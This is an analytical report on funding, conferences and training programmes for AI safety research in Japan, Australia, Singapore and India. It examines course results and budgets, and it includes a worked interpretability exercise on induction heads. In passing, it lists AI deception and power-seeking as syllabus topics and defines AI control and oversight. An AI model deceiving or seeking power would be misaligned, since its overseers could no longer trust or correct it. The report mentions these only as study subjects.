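Volunteers are already doing the paperwork for a regranting nonprofit like the one in Koskinen's example, which cuts 100 applications to 25. If *n* people each apply to *m* funders, they write *n* × *m* applications, whereas with an intermediary the total is *n* + *m*. The saving grows with the community. With 40 people and ten funders, the total would be 50 applications instead of 400.

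The count overstates the saving, because an application for 20 projects takes longer to write than an application for one. But besides accepting foreign money for people who can't, the nonprofit could help applicants improve vague plans. With a reserve, it could also support researchers between grants.

Koskinen expects setting up the nonprofit and managing its applications to cost less than 2% of the $2.1 million, or under $42,000. That is less than the cost of employing one person. If staff paid $40 an hour spent 30 hours assessing each of 20 applicants, that would cost $24,000, leaving less than $18,000 for applications to foreign funders, accounts and legal advice. This may be possible with volunteers, but the nonprofit is meant to end the community's dependence on them.

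Applying through a single intermediary also means that everyone could go without funding at once. Suppose there are five funders, each with a 10% chance of accepting any application. A researcher who applies to all five has a 41% chance of getting at least one grant, and if 20 researchers do this separately, some will almost certainly succeed. If the nonprofit makes one application to each funder on behalf of all 20, there is a 59% chance that nobody gets anything. A joint application might do better than 10%, since a funder can check one organisation more thoroughly than 20 strangers. And if funders refuse Japanese applicants for the same reasons, as the 2026 results suggest they might, applying separately offers less protection than this calculation implies.

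The nonprofit's committee would have great power in a small community. A researcher it rejected would have nowhere else to apply in Japan, and foreign funders might take the rejection as a bad sign. Koskinen wants the nonprofit to encourage applicants to explain better how their work would reduce the risks from AI. This is useful advice, but it could also steer them towards whatever the committee already finds convincing. ALIGN could struggle to get funding for its work on stable societies of humans and machines from a committee that preferred experiments on current models.

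Koskinen also runs one of the groups that would receive money. The nonprofit could manage this conflict of interest by having members leave the room when their own groups come up, asking outsiders to assess some proposals, and leaving applicants free to approach foreign funders directly. With these safeguards, people in Japan would have more influence over which research gets money than they have now, when funders in California and London make nearly all the decisions.

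### Why the state institute's money goes elsewhere

Japan's state AI safety institute has far more money than all these groups together. According to Japan AISI's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026), the institute opened in February 2024, after the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on principles for advanced AI. Koskinen gives its budget as $56 million and complains that none of it goes to groups concerned with the most extreme risks. The $2.1 million gap he describes is less than 4% of the institute's budget.

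*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan from Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the institute, confirms the figure of ¥8.8 billion. The money comes from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, which adds to the year's ordinary budget, so the institute can't count on receiving as much every year. The previous year's supplementary budget provided ¥380 million.

The new money came to about $1.8 million for each of the institute's 31 staff, some of whom also worked elsewhere. They can't spend that much on their own work, so they have to pay others to do some of it. The Cabinet Office's plan includes safety tests for Japanese-language output, guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, and preparations for testing the most advanced models before release. A national research institute, AIST, is to study the safety of robots that work alongside people.

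The contractors are usually companies. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), describes the funding for part of this work. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to METI, which passes it to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), the public body that houses the institute. The IPA then commissions private companies. The products METI expects include a guide to AI agents, a tool for testing them, three datasets and a program for evaluating AI.

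This system leaves little room for volunteer groups. The institute runs no grant programme, so a group with its own research idea would have to bid for work that officials had already specified. Koskinen adds that each payment or partnership requires so much paperwork that the institute avoids small ones. Japan's other public money for AI safety research also goes through schemes designed for companies and consortia.

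Koskinen also blames the mandate, arguing that the ministries above the institute mainly want to attract AI investment. The official plans give his argument a good deal of support. METI wants its project to increase private investment, and the Cabinet Office's draft defines the institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

But the same draft tasks the institute with preventing AI incidents that threaten lives, property or national security. Its road map includes tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and many of the volunteers would be glad to work on those. The way the institute buys research therefore explains their exclusion better than its mandate does.

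Koskinen calls the institute's budget overabundant, but in an April 2026 assessment Japan's Cabinet Office blamed the institute's poor record on a shortage of money and staff. The office wrote that the institute couldn't build evaluation tools or test models by itself. It had distributed datasets made by the National Institute of Informatics and published a tool built by NEC and other contractors, but had not checked AI systems for hidden backdoors. Koskinen and the Cabinet Office may both be right, because the institute received its large supplement before it had the people to use it.

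The government is trying to hire them. It plans for the institute to have 60 staff within a year and 100 by fiscal 2028, and the prime minister has set a goal of 200, to match Britain's. It is recruiting AI engineers and has asked ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years each. Koskinen complains that many staff arrive through ordinary government channels and know or care little about AI safety. The loans fit the first claim but don't establish the second. He also says that many of the institute's leaders are still executives at large technology companies. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive, but at the insurance group Sompo.

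Some of the institute's money already reaches the volunteer community indirectly. The Tokyo engineer's employer has a contract with the institute and the Cabinet Office to build an environment for testing advanced models. The engineer is therefore paid for safety work, in addition to doing unpaid research with Shiba AI Lab. ALIGN may have another route to this money, since RIKEN, where Takahashi leads a laboratory, is one of the institute's five partner organisations.

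The Cabinet Office also wants to make it easier for researchers to work with the institute, and to build a community around it and its partners. So far, AI Safety Tokyo and the institute have mostly run events together. Koskinen thinks winning officials over would take many private meetings, and that no volunteer wants to hold them unpaid. A Western grant for one person to hold those meetings might bring in more money than it cost. If it did, the groups would have a funder in Japan, but officials would choose the questions if the money came as contracts.

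### People who leave the field

The MATS and ARENA graduates who gave up safety research in Japan are part of a larger group. Koskinen knows about a dozen people who came from abroad, did independent research for around six months, found no funding and left the field. He has talked to roughly a third of the community and guesses that the true number is two to four times as high, or 24 to 48 people.

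That estimate assumes that the people he hasn't met resemble those he has. He directs an English-speaking group, so he probably meets a larger share of the foreigners than of the Japanese researchers, and multiplying by three could give too high a number. But he may never have met people who gave up quickly, which could make the number too low. He also gives no figure for those who came from abroad and stayed, so nobody can calculate what share of arrivals Japan loses.

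These people left safety research altogether rather than moving from Tokyo to safety jobs in Berkeley or London, so the Western organisations that trained them lost them too. If most departures from Japan are like this, brain drain is the wrong thing for funders to worry about. Six more months of salary might have kept some of these people in research, but for others a second short grant would only have postponed the problem.

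Koskinen has also spoken to dozens of people in the field who say they would rather live in Japan than in the United States or London if funding were easier to get. Some would probably change their minds once they had a job offer from each country, but the people who moved to Japan without a salary have already acted on that preference.

### The conference leaves Tokyo

Japan had an international AI safety conference every year from 2023 to 2025. The speaker counts in the table include only speakers the organisers named.

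| Year | Conference | Hosts | Format | Named speakers from institutions in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Japan Alignment Conference | Conjecture and Araya | n/a | n/a |
| 2024 | Technical AI Safety Conference, Tokyo | AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research | Two days, 18 talks | 1 of 9 |
| 2025 | Technical AI Safety Conference, Tokyo | AI Safety Tokyo | One afternoon, two workshops | 1 of 2 |
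| 2026 | Technical AI Safety Conference, Oxford | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Noeon Research | One day, eight talks and two panels | 0 of 8 |

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and Araya, a Japanese company, hosted the first conference. A $72,827 workshop grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 may have helped pay for it, but neither Koskinen nor AI Safety Tokyo mentions the grant in describing the conferences. Participants who already knew about alignment said they got little out of the event.

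AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon planned the 2024 conference to be useful to experts as well. AI Safety Tokyo's *Announcing TAIS 2024* says the organisers chose Tokyo for access to Japanese research and specialists. In its Japanese publicity, the group promised work particular to Japan, such as singular learning theory, artificial life and research on consciousness. It also mistranslated "singular learning theory" as something like "solo learning theory", which shows how hard it was for volunteers to present even Japanese ideas to a Japanese audience.

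In its report on the event, AI Safety Tokyo counted 105 people in the room, including speakers. About 400 watched online, though never more than 18 at once. Eight of the nine speakers it named came from organisations abroad, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MATS, and one came from Araya. The organisers probably named the best-known speakers, so the Japanese share of all 19 speakers may have been higher.

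The audience was also largely foreign. Most attendees lived in Japan, but only 20%, or about 21 people, were native Japanese speakers. The organisers had advertised in Japanese and written to many Japanese universities, but they couldn't afford simultaneous translation. They suggested that people uncomfortable in English had stayed away, or that migrants in Japan were more interested in AI safety than Japanese people.

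One of the organisers' goals was to show Japanese researchers new to the field how technical safety research works, and they were certain that they had achieved it. But so few native Japanese speakers attended that the organisers can have reached only a few of these researchers. The conference did more for people who already lived in Japan and worked in English. Of the 68 people who answered the feedback survey, 45% reported meeting a new research collaborator, although it was too early to say whether these contacts would lead to anything.

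For the following year, AI Safety Tokyo's *Tokyo AI Safety 2025 Call for Papers* (2024) invited work that would help build safety research capacity in Japan. The event was shorter than the previous year's. Ryota Kanai of Araya led one workshop and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI led the other, according to Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* (2025). The event page lists 169 attendees, but the room had only 120 seats, so the number probably includes people who registered and didn't come.

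The 2026 conference took place in Oxford on 14 May. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (Technical AI Safety Conference, 2026) lists eight speakers, none of whom worked at an institution in Japan. Two people from Noeon took part in a panel, which one of them, Rogers, moderated. Another panel covered AI governance in the United States, China and the European Union, and no talk had Japan in its title. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, who had shared the prize for best poster in Tokyo two years earlier, gave the first talk.

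The organisers gave no reason for the move on the conference page. Koskinen, whose group had hosted the conference in Tokyo, says it moved because it was good enough for Noeon to propose it to Oxford and Tokyo had no funded community able to keep it. He says this in an appeal for funds, so it would be better to have Noeon's account as well.

Travel may have been another reason. After the 2024 conference, one participant named jet lag as the main obstacle to returning, and another doubted that they could find money for the trip. At least four of the eight speakers in 2026 worked at universities in Oxford, Cambridge or London and could reach the conference by train. Bringing the same speakers to Tokyo would have cost much more. The venue also had room for 300 people.

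Japan lost its only annual international conference in the field when it moved to Oxford, but the country still has seminars, panel talks and courses. Japanese speakers may lose less than the conference's reputation suggests, since few of them attended. Researchers in Japan who want to meet possible mentors and employers from abroad lose more, because they now have to pay for a flight to Britain.

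The conference also depended heavily on one company, Noeon, which employed both hosts of the 2025 event and remained a partner when the conference moved to Oxford. AI Safety Tokyo is no longer a partner. To hold an international conference in Tokyo again, a funder would need to pay for an organiser there as well as a venue. Of the two, Japanese groups could get a grant only for the venue in 2026.

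## A London engineering course taught in Asian cities

TARA Tokyo, one of only two Japanese groups with regular funding for staff, is part of an Australian programme that teaches a curriculum from London. Yanni Kyriacos, who then co-led AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, launched the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) in Sydney and Melbourne in March 2025. Participants meet on 14 Saturdays, so they can take part without leaving their jobs or moving.

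The curriculum comes from ARENA, which runs a five-week, full-time course at LISA's office in London. In autumn 2025 ARENA had about 280 applicants and taught 27 people, including some from South Korea and the Philippines. *ARENA*, a web page by a member of a study group that worked through the exercises, traces them to a bootcamp by Redwood Research, a Californian safety organisation.

ARENA depends heavily on one American funder. Open Philanthropy supported it in July 2024 and granted it $1 million in January 2025. ARENA thanked the funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, after the autumn course. TARA uses ARENA's material free, with permission.

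### What participants learn

The course begins with neural networks and moves on to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Participants then study mechanistic interpretability, or working out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. The evaluations unit covers tests for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. In London, participants also spend a week on reinforcement learning, a way of training a system with rewards, which developers use to make chatbots behave as people prefer.

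TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* describes the 2025 course. The course's organisers fitted roughly one day of the London course into each Saturday. The whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so they left some of it out.

| Topic | ARENA in London, full-time | TARA in 2025, Saturdays |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1 week, optional | 3 weeks |
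| Transformers and interpretability | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 week | Omitted |
| Evaluations | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| Final project | 1 week | 3 weeks |

TARA therefore taught about 11 of the London course's 20 days of material before the projects began. Several participants asked for reinforcement learning, and the 2026 announcement includes it.

A Saturday session runs from 9:30 to 5:00 and starts with an hour's lecture. Participants then program in pairs, taking turns writing the code and checking it. TARA changed the pairs every week so that people would meet everyone in their city's group, but some participants felt that differences in skill held them back. At ARENA in London, participants instead report each day on how the pairing went, and software uses their answers to choose later partners.

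For the final project, participants choose a question, work on it for three weeks and present the result. One 2025 participant used linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) to test how a chess-playing model represents the game. Others added tests to a public library of evaluations. Choosing their own topic gives participants some practice in setting research questions. TARA is considering ready-made project proposals, which might produce better work, but the proposal writers would then set the questions.

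### An exercise with repeated words

Induction heads are among the interpretability topics in London. The example below shows how a pair might study them, with invented numbers.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates the probability of every possible next token. Inside a transformer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions so far. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head puts most of its weight on whatever followed that token the first time. This helps the model continue a repeated pattern.

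The pair gives a small model four random words, then the same four again:

lamp river seven cat lamp river seven cat

First they measure how well the model predicts each word, usually by the loss, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Knowledge of English doesn't help to predict random words, so in the first half the model can only guess. With 50,000 possible tokens, the loss there is about 10.8. If the model gives "river" a probability of 0.5 after the second "lamp", the loss falls to 0.7, so some part of the model must be using the repetition.

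Next they look for the head responsible. Let *n* be the number of random words and *A*(*j*, *k*) the weight that a head at position *j* puts on position *k*. The word at position *i* appears again at position *n* + *i*, and the word that followed it the first time is at *i* + 1. The pair scores every head with

score = average of *A*(*n* + *i*, *i* + 1), for *i* from 1 to *n* − 1

With four words, the second "lamp" is at position 5 and the first "river" is at position 2. Four words are too few for a reliable test, so the pair repeats it with 50. A head that spread its weight evenly would score between 0.01 and 0.02, so a head that scores 0.8 is a strong candidate.

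A high score shows where the head gets its information, but the model's predictions may not depend on that head. To test this, the pair sets the head's output to zero and runs the text again. If the loss in the second half jumps from 0.7 to 9, and switching off low-scoring heads changes little, they have good evidence that the model uses this head to predict the second half.

The pair can then ask how the induction head finds the right place. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the previous word to each position. The position of "river" therefore contains information about "lamp", which the induction head can match to the second "lamp". If the pair switches off the earlier head, the induction head's score should fall.

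It's easy to write *i* instead of *i* + 1 in the scoring formula. The program still runs, but it measures the weight on the first "lamp", so a real induction head scores almost zero. An experienced teacher would probably spot the mistake in a minute, but two beginners could spend an afternoon looking for it.

### One teacher for 26 people

TARA's teaching assistants work remotely. They give the lecture by video, answer questions online and support the projects. For 2026, TARA planned to assign each assistant about 26 participants in two cities with similar time zones. Three or four assistants would cover three such pairs of cities.

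Twenty-six people make 13 pairs, so if the lecture and lunch take two hours, the assistant has five and a half hours left, or about 25 minutes for each pair. That is enough to fix several mistakes like the one in the scoring formula, as long as the pairs don't all get stuck at once. In London, participants can ask an assistant in the same room, and several praised how quickly they got help.

Australian participants seem to have managed well with less contact. On average, they were moderately to very confident that they could explain each week's ideas to a newcomer, though nobody tested their understanding. They put their chance of finishing the ARENA curriculum alone at 42% on average. The fixed weekly meeting may therefore matter as much as the teaching.

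Remote teaching also keeps the course cheap. The 2025 round cost A$18,880, or A$899 for each of the 21 people who started. TARA later added that this figure excludes the organisers' time, because they volunteered or were paid from other grants. Its organisers still think the model costs a fifth to a fifteenth as much as an in-person fellowship. The saving would be smaller in a new city without volunteers or a free room.

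The London office is harder to copy than the exercises. Of 26 people who told ARENA what they had gained most from the autumn 2025 course, 14 mentioned personal connections in the field and 11 mentioned technical skills. Participants met researchers from other organisations at lunch and at evening talks. A Saturday group in Singapore can do the same exercises but would have to arrange such meetings itself.

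### From Sydney to Tokyo, and perhaps Delhi

In January 2026 TARA was considering seven cities. By the end of February Taipei was no longer on the list, and TARA had accepted about 75 people in the other six (Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore), with room for nine more people. The round was due to run from 7 March to 13 June.

Koskinen's list of Japanese groups includes three part-time teaching assistants in Tokyo, which suggests that the cohort there went ahead. But TARA's later publicity includes no participant numbers or completion rates for Tokyo or Singapore.

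For the second round of 2026, TARA named 12 target cities, including Bangalore, Delhi, Hyderabad, Tokyo and Singapore but not Seoul. It would decide where to run the course after seeing how many strong applicants each city had, so the Indian cities were still only candidates when applications closed in July.

Singapore already had other options for AI safety training. A participant's *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore, Sep 25* describes nine days of intensive training there in 2025. TARA is distinctive because it serves people who can't take even a short break for full-time study. In its first round, 45% of participants were full-time professionals.

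### Results from Australia

All of TARA's published career results come from the people who took the course in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025.

| Time | Result | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| End of the course | 90% finished | 19 of 21 |
| End of the course | One had an offer from a research programme, and three others had part-time safety roles | 4 of 19 |
| Six months later | 29% had won further fellowships and 29% had moved into safety roles | No number given |
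| Within a year | 60% had won a fellowship or found a safety role | 9 of 15 tracked |

The completion rate is impressive for a free course that takes 14 Saturdays. Participants paid a deposit of A$150 and got A$165 back if they attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. The deposit and selective admissions probably both helped. TARA accepted fewer than half of its 46 applicants.

The six-month percentages can't refer to the 19 graduates, because five of 19 is 26% and six is 32%. They would fit six of the 21 people who started, or a survey answered by 17 or 14 people. Some people may also have had both a fellowship and a role. If nobody did, the combined figure was already about 58% at six months and hardly changed by the end of the year.

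The result after a year comes from so few people that luck could have moved it a long way. One way to show this is Wilson's 95% interval for a proportion *p* among *n* people, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For nine of 15, *p* is 0.6 and the interval runs from about 36% to 80%. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere in that range if these graduates were a random sample of everyone who might take such a course.

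Four of the 19 graduates are missing, and the other 15 are not a random sample, because people who found jobs in the field are easier to trace than people who went back to their old work. If none of the missing four succeeded, the rate among all graduates was 9 of 19, or 47%. If all of them did, it was 13 of 19, or 68%. According to an analysis of a 2025 alumni survey by MATS, the survey has the same bias, since successful alumni were more likely to answer.

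One person changing jobs can also move the figure by seven percentage points. Zac Broeren took the 2025 course and later became TARA's technical programme manager. That is a real job in the field, but if he is one of the nine, TARA raised its own success rate by hiring him.

Before the course began, Kyriacos set a stricter target in *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, aiming for more than half of the participants to move into AI safety roles within 12 months. The published 60% includes people who had only won a fellowship, so it doesn't show whether TARA met that target.

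Some of TARA's satisfaction figures changed between publications. The 2025 report gives an average score of 9.43 out of 10 for willingness to recommend the course. In January 2026 this seems to have become "94% of participants would recommend the program", which is a different claim. The reported share of participants who felt more motivated to work in AI safety rose from 79% (15 of 19) to 89%. These look like careless summaries and matter less than the career results, but they are a reason to ask for the underlying numbers.

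Even a complete record of all 19 graduates wouldn't show what difference TARA made. Its participants could already program, wanted to work in AI safety and were willing to spend their Saturdays on the course. Some would have found a fellowship anyway. If that was true of six of the nine successful graduates, the course was responsible for three successes among the 15 people tracked.

TARA could start by following up the 25 applicants it rejected in 2025. They would make an imperfect comparison group, because TARA presumably chose the stronger candidates. A better test would be to draw lots among borderline applicants when a city has too few places, then follow up both groups. The 2026 round would also give a more precise success rate. If 84 people started and 90% finished, about 76 would graduate. If TARA traced all of them and the success rate was near 60%, the margin of error would be about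 11 percentage points.

The Australian results may not apply in Asia. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and paid for TARA's first round, knew the Australian field well and thought its people were strong. He noted that Australians can get British and American work visas fairly easily. A graduate in Delhi or Manila may find it harder to take up an offer abroad, and one looking for work in Japan would find very few paid safety posts.

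### Does a fellowship in London count?

TARA's count of further fellowships includes SPAR and LASR Labs. SPAR matches participants with mentors for three months of part-time, remote research, so a TARA graduate in Tokyo could join without leaving home. To join LASR Labs, the graduate would have to move, at least temporarily, because it requires participants to work full-time in London, in the same building as ARENA.

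Kyriacos and Kidd had different hopes for the course from the start. Kyriacos wanted a larger local community and expected Australia to create a government AI safety institute that would need technical staff. Kidd hoped to help people who couldn't take a month off to attend ARENA. He also saw easy emigration to the Bay Area and London as a point in the project's favour, although people who left would be a loss to the community Kyriacos wanted to build.

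A fellowship is better seen as further training than as a final result. For someone in a city with no senior researchers, three months in London may be the quickest way to learn to run a project. Whether the city benefits depends on what the person does next, and TARA doesn't publish where its graduates live or who employs them. It could publish both in an anonymous table with one row per graduate.

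TARA says it gave people too little support after the 2025 course, and it wants to guide future graduates towards MATS, LASR and full-time roles. This is sensible advice for an individual, since those programmes have mentors and money. But if Tokyo's best graduates all follow it, the Tokyo course will serve as an introduction to programmes in Berkeley and London, at least until some of them return.

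### What stays in the city

The contacts between participants are probably the most lasting thing a remotely taught course gives a city. After the last Saturday session, the city has a dozen or so people who have worked together for three months. In a group of 14, each person can work with 11 of the 13 others during the taught weeks. They know who is good at what, and they could start a reading group or a research project without asking anyone abroad.

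Dan Wilhelm, who taught the 2025 course remotely, is now a visiting researcher in Cambridge, England. Participants in Sydney and Melbourne can still write to him, but he can't introduce them to local employers or supervise a long project in person.

Graduates could replace the remote teacher, but the 2025 course didn't fully prepare them to. TARA requires its assistants to have completed most or all of the ARENA curriculum, and the course covered only about half of it. Graduates would have to study much of the rest on their own before they could teach. Adding reinforcement learning to the course would leave them less to study.

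For the second round of 2026, TARA offered teachers A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, or roughly A$14,500 over 14 weeks, which is attractive pay for part-time work. Teachers could work in Indian, Australian or New Zealand time zones. If TARA hired someone in Hyderabad, the city would gain an experienced teacher as well as a class, but the contract would be short and TARA would still choose the material.

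Tokyo may be further along. Its three part-time assistants are as many as TARA planned for a whole region, which suggests that people in Tokyo help the remote teacher. If the assistants are local and later supervise graduates' research, the city will gain mentors.

Organisers in Singapore planned to use the same curriculum with more local control. Manifund's *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)* is a proposal for a full-time, four-week camp for 12 people in June 2025. The organisers copied parts of TARA's grant application without credit. After Kidd pointed this out, they apologised, acknowledged TARA and renamed the camp RECAP.

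Alumni of ARENA and MATS would teach some of the course in person at the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Singapore's state AI safety institute already paid the project director's salary and had given him about S$30,000 for student programmes. The organisers asked donors on Manifund for another $15,300. They hoped to place graduates at the state institute or with safety teams abroad.

The plan shows that a London curriculum can be combined with local teachers and local public money. It also shows one way training abroad can benefit a country, since the instructors had learned the material in Western programmes and would teach it in Singapore. The proposal predates the camp, so it is not evidence that the teaching worked or that graduates found jobs. A RECAP participant who struggled with induction heads in June could have returned to the same teacher in September with a research idea.

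## Online courses and local cohorts in India

TARA named three Indian cities as possible sites in 2026, but its course suits people who can already program and can spare 14 Saturdays. People in India who want an easier start can take a free online course from BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit founded in 2022, or join one of several Indian groups that teach similar material.

### How a BlueDot course works

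Most people begin with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour introduction to where AI is heading and how to reduce its risks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Participants can then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes a 30-hour course that takes either six days or six weeks. In each of the six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then discuss the material on Zoom for two hours with about eight others and an expert facilitator. Like ARENA's students, they study interpretability, evaluations and training on human feedback. They also study AI control, which limits the harm a model could do even if it tried to cause harm, and scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly.

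The course no longer includes a project. Graduates can apply separately for a 30-hour Project Sprint, in which an expert advises them every week while they produce a piece of research or engineering. BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses?* describes the older format, in which eight weeks of study led straight into a four-week project. The new format is easier to fit around a job, but someone who stops after the 30 hours has less to show an employer.

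Admission to BlueDot Impact's courses depends on a written application. In 2024, staff decided mostly on the answers to three open questions, with a slight preference for professionals, according to BlueDot's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Staff later looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that they should probably have accepted them. A BlueDot employee has said that some good candidates write poor applications, and that others get in only on their third or fourth attempt. Relying on written answers could disadvantage applicants who are less fluent in written English, although BlueDot hasn't published acceptance rates by country. In March 2025, it was accepting 28% of applicants to its alignment course and 47% to its governance course.

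About 2,500 people took a BlueDot Impact course in 2024. The organisation had trained about 5,000 people in total when it published its *Course portfolio vision* in 2025, and it now claims more than 10,000. These totals don't show how many participants live in India.

BlueDot Impact says on its home page that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, but BlueDot says on its technical course page only that hundreds of alumni now work on making AI go well. It gives no definition or sample size alongside the 25% figure, which may cover only recent graduates or may include fellowships and work outside AI safety.

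### Three ways to take part from India

People in India who enrol directly with BlueDot say when they are free, and staff try to place them in a group that meets at those times. The other members may live anywhere, so participants may make contacts abroad before they meet anyone in the field in India.

BlueDot's staff look for promising participants and introduce them to employers and to the people who run fellowships, a service BlueDot calls a "talent pipeline". The course page names eight fellowships that alumni have joined, including MATS, LASR and SPAR, and 25 organisations where alumni work, none of them Indian. A promotional list favours famous names, so some graduates may well work in India, but a newcomer reading it will get the impression that a successful career leads to California, London or Washington.

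BlueDot's newer grants could make it easier for graduates to stay in India. BlueDot offers up to $20,000 for a project and between $20,000 and $200,000 for someone who leaves a job to move into AI safety. A graduate in Pune could use a career grant to do research there, and India's foreign-contribution law makes some allowance for stipends to individuals. But the graduate would still need a mentor, and another source of income when the grant ended.

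BlueDot Impact also hosts events for people in India, and 107 people registered for its *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event* on 4 February 2026, which offered short talks about organising in the country. Two weeks later, during the government's AI summit in Delhi, other organisers held an AI safety mixer at their own expense. About 80 people registered and 30 to 40 came. The organisers found the community larger than they had expected, but many people working on safety in India didn't know about one another. National events can help them find one another in a way that an online group of strangers from eight countries can't.

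The third way is through a local group that uses BlueDot's material. BlueDot Impact (2026) offers such groups two arrangements.

| | Independent course | Official BlueDot cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects participants | The local group | BlueDot, through its usual application |
| Who can lead it | Anyone | A former BlueDot facilitator or someone with deep knowledge of the field |
| Facilitator's pay | Whatever the group can raise | BlueDot's normal rate |
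| What participants receive | Whatever the group offers | A certificate, career support and access to BlueDot's online community |
| If few applicants meet BlueDot's standard | The course can still run | BlueDot cancels the cohort |

An independent group may adapt the readings and exercises as long as it credits BlueDot and uses its own name for the course. The group controls what it teaches and whom it admits, but has to raise its own money. BlueDot also asks these groups to tell it about outstanding participants. This could help a student in a city with no employers in the field, and it also means a course with an Indian organiser can end up recruiting for the same fellowships as BlueDot's own courses.

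In August 2023, the *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship* offered weekly reading groups, based on a selection from BlueDot's course, to any student at IIT Delhi, one of India's leading engineering universities. A year later, Axiom Futures' *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* advertised eight to ten weeks of seminars for students and young professionals.

### AI Safety India's ten weeks

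AI Safety India, a volunteer group, planned something more ambitious in 2025. Its founder, Aditya Raj, had started an effective altruism group at the National Institute of Technology in Agartala, taken courses from BlueDot and a Hungarian group, and led discussions for AI Safety Collab, which gives local groups shared course material and facilitators.

The course, Fundamentals of Safe AI, was to run online from June to mid-August, with eight weeks of study and a two-week supervised project. Participants would meet in groups of five to ten and spend six to ten hours a week, so it would take at least twice as much time as BlueDot's current technical course. It was free and required no background in AI safety.

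The team wanted to start by training more than 100 people. Promising graduates would then join an in-person research fellowship in India similar to MATS, and in a third phase they would write and submit papers. The last two phases matter most for local research because they would give graduates something to do in India after the introductory course. The team set no date for either phase in the course announcements.

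AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, a request for money on Manifund, raised nothing. It set out three budgets.

| Budget | Total | Pay for staff and facilitators | Cost per person with 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $6,710 | None | $67 |
| Expected | $34,210 | $25,000 | $342 |
| Ambitious | $61,710 | $50,000 | $617 |

Software took up $6,000 of the minimum budget, including $1,500 each for Zoom and Google Meet, which have much the same function. AI Safety Collab had taught about 400 people for little more than the price of a Zoom account, so a donor could reasonably have asked for a cheaper plan. The proposed pay was modest, at $20 an hour for the programme director and $30 an hour for each of the ten facilitators needed to teach 100 participants in groups of ten.

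AI Safety India doesn't appear to have published how many people applied to its course, finished it or went on to further work. ENAIS, the European network that runs AI Safety Collab, reports that 63% of participants in its earlier rounds completed the course. The Indian course's completion rate could be very different, since the two programmes had different organisers and workloads.

### What the course took from abroad

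The team adapted its curriculum from the AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, and added coding exercises and small projects. AI Safety India's *Applications Open* cites BlueDot and the Atlas as inspiration for the projects and assignments.

The published outline contains very little about India. Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar's *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (2024), a course from two Indian institutions, is a useful comparison. The table also draws on the outline in AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1)*.

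| | BlueDot's technical course | AI Safety India | Kumaraguru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 hours | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Technical topics | Human feedback, interpretability, evaluations, control, oversight | Alignment, interpretability, robustness | Attacks on models, interpretability, privacy, fairness |
| Law and governance | In a separate course | General frameworks and ethics | Indian, European and American rules |
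| Project | In a separate 30-hour sprint | Two weeks, supervised | None listed |
| Material about India | None listed | None listed | India's data protection law and a session on the Indian context |

AI Safety India's plan was more Indian in its organisation than in its content, although its outline is short and facilitators may have added Indian examples. The team had agreements with two Indian universities, hoped to hold meetups at IIT Madras and in Agartala, and had an adviser at the Indian Institute of Science. But it recruited participants worldwide, so some groups might have had only one or two members in India.

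Local material matters most in governance, where a student who wants to advise a ministry in Delhi needs to know Indian law and which officials deal with AI. Kumaraguru and colleagues covered some of this in their syllabus, which also included subjects that worry Western safety groups, such as rogue AGI, deception and power-seeking by AI systems.

### A week in the hills for $35

Some Indian organisers have tried meeting in person instead. *Reflections from Ooty Retreat 2.0*, a report by the organisers, describes a week-long retreat in June 2025 in Ooty, a hill town in southern India. It reports that 25 people applied and that the organisers chose 15 after each had interviewed them separately by video.

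Each participant paid about $35 for seven days, including three meals a day. The whole group paid about $525, so AI Safety India's software budget would have covered 11 such weeks. The full cost was probably higher, because the organisers gave their time and felt lucky to get the venue.

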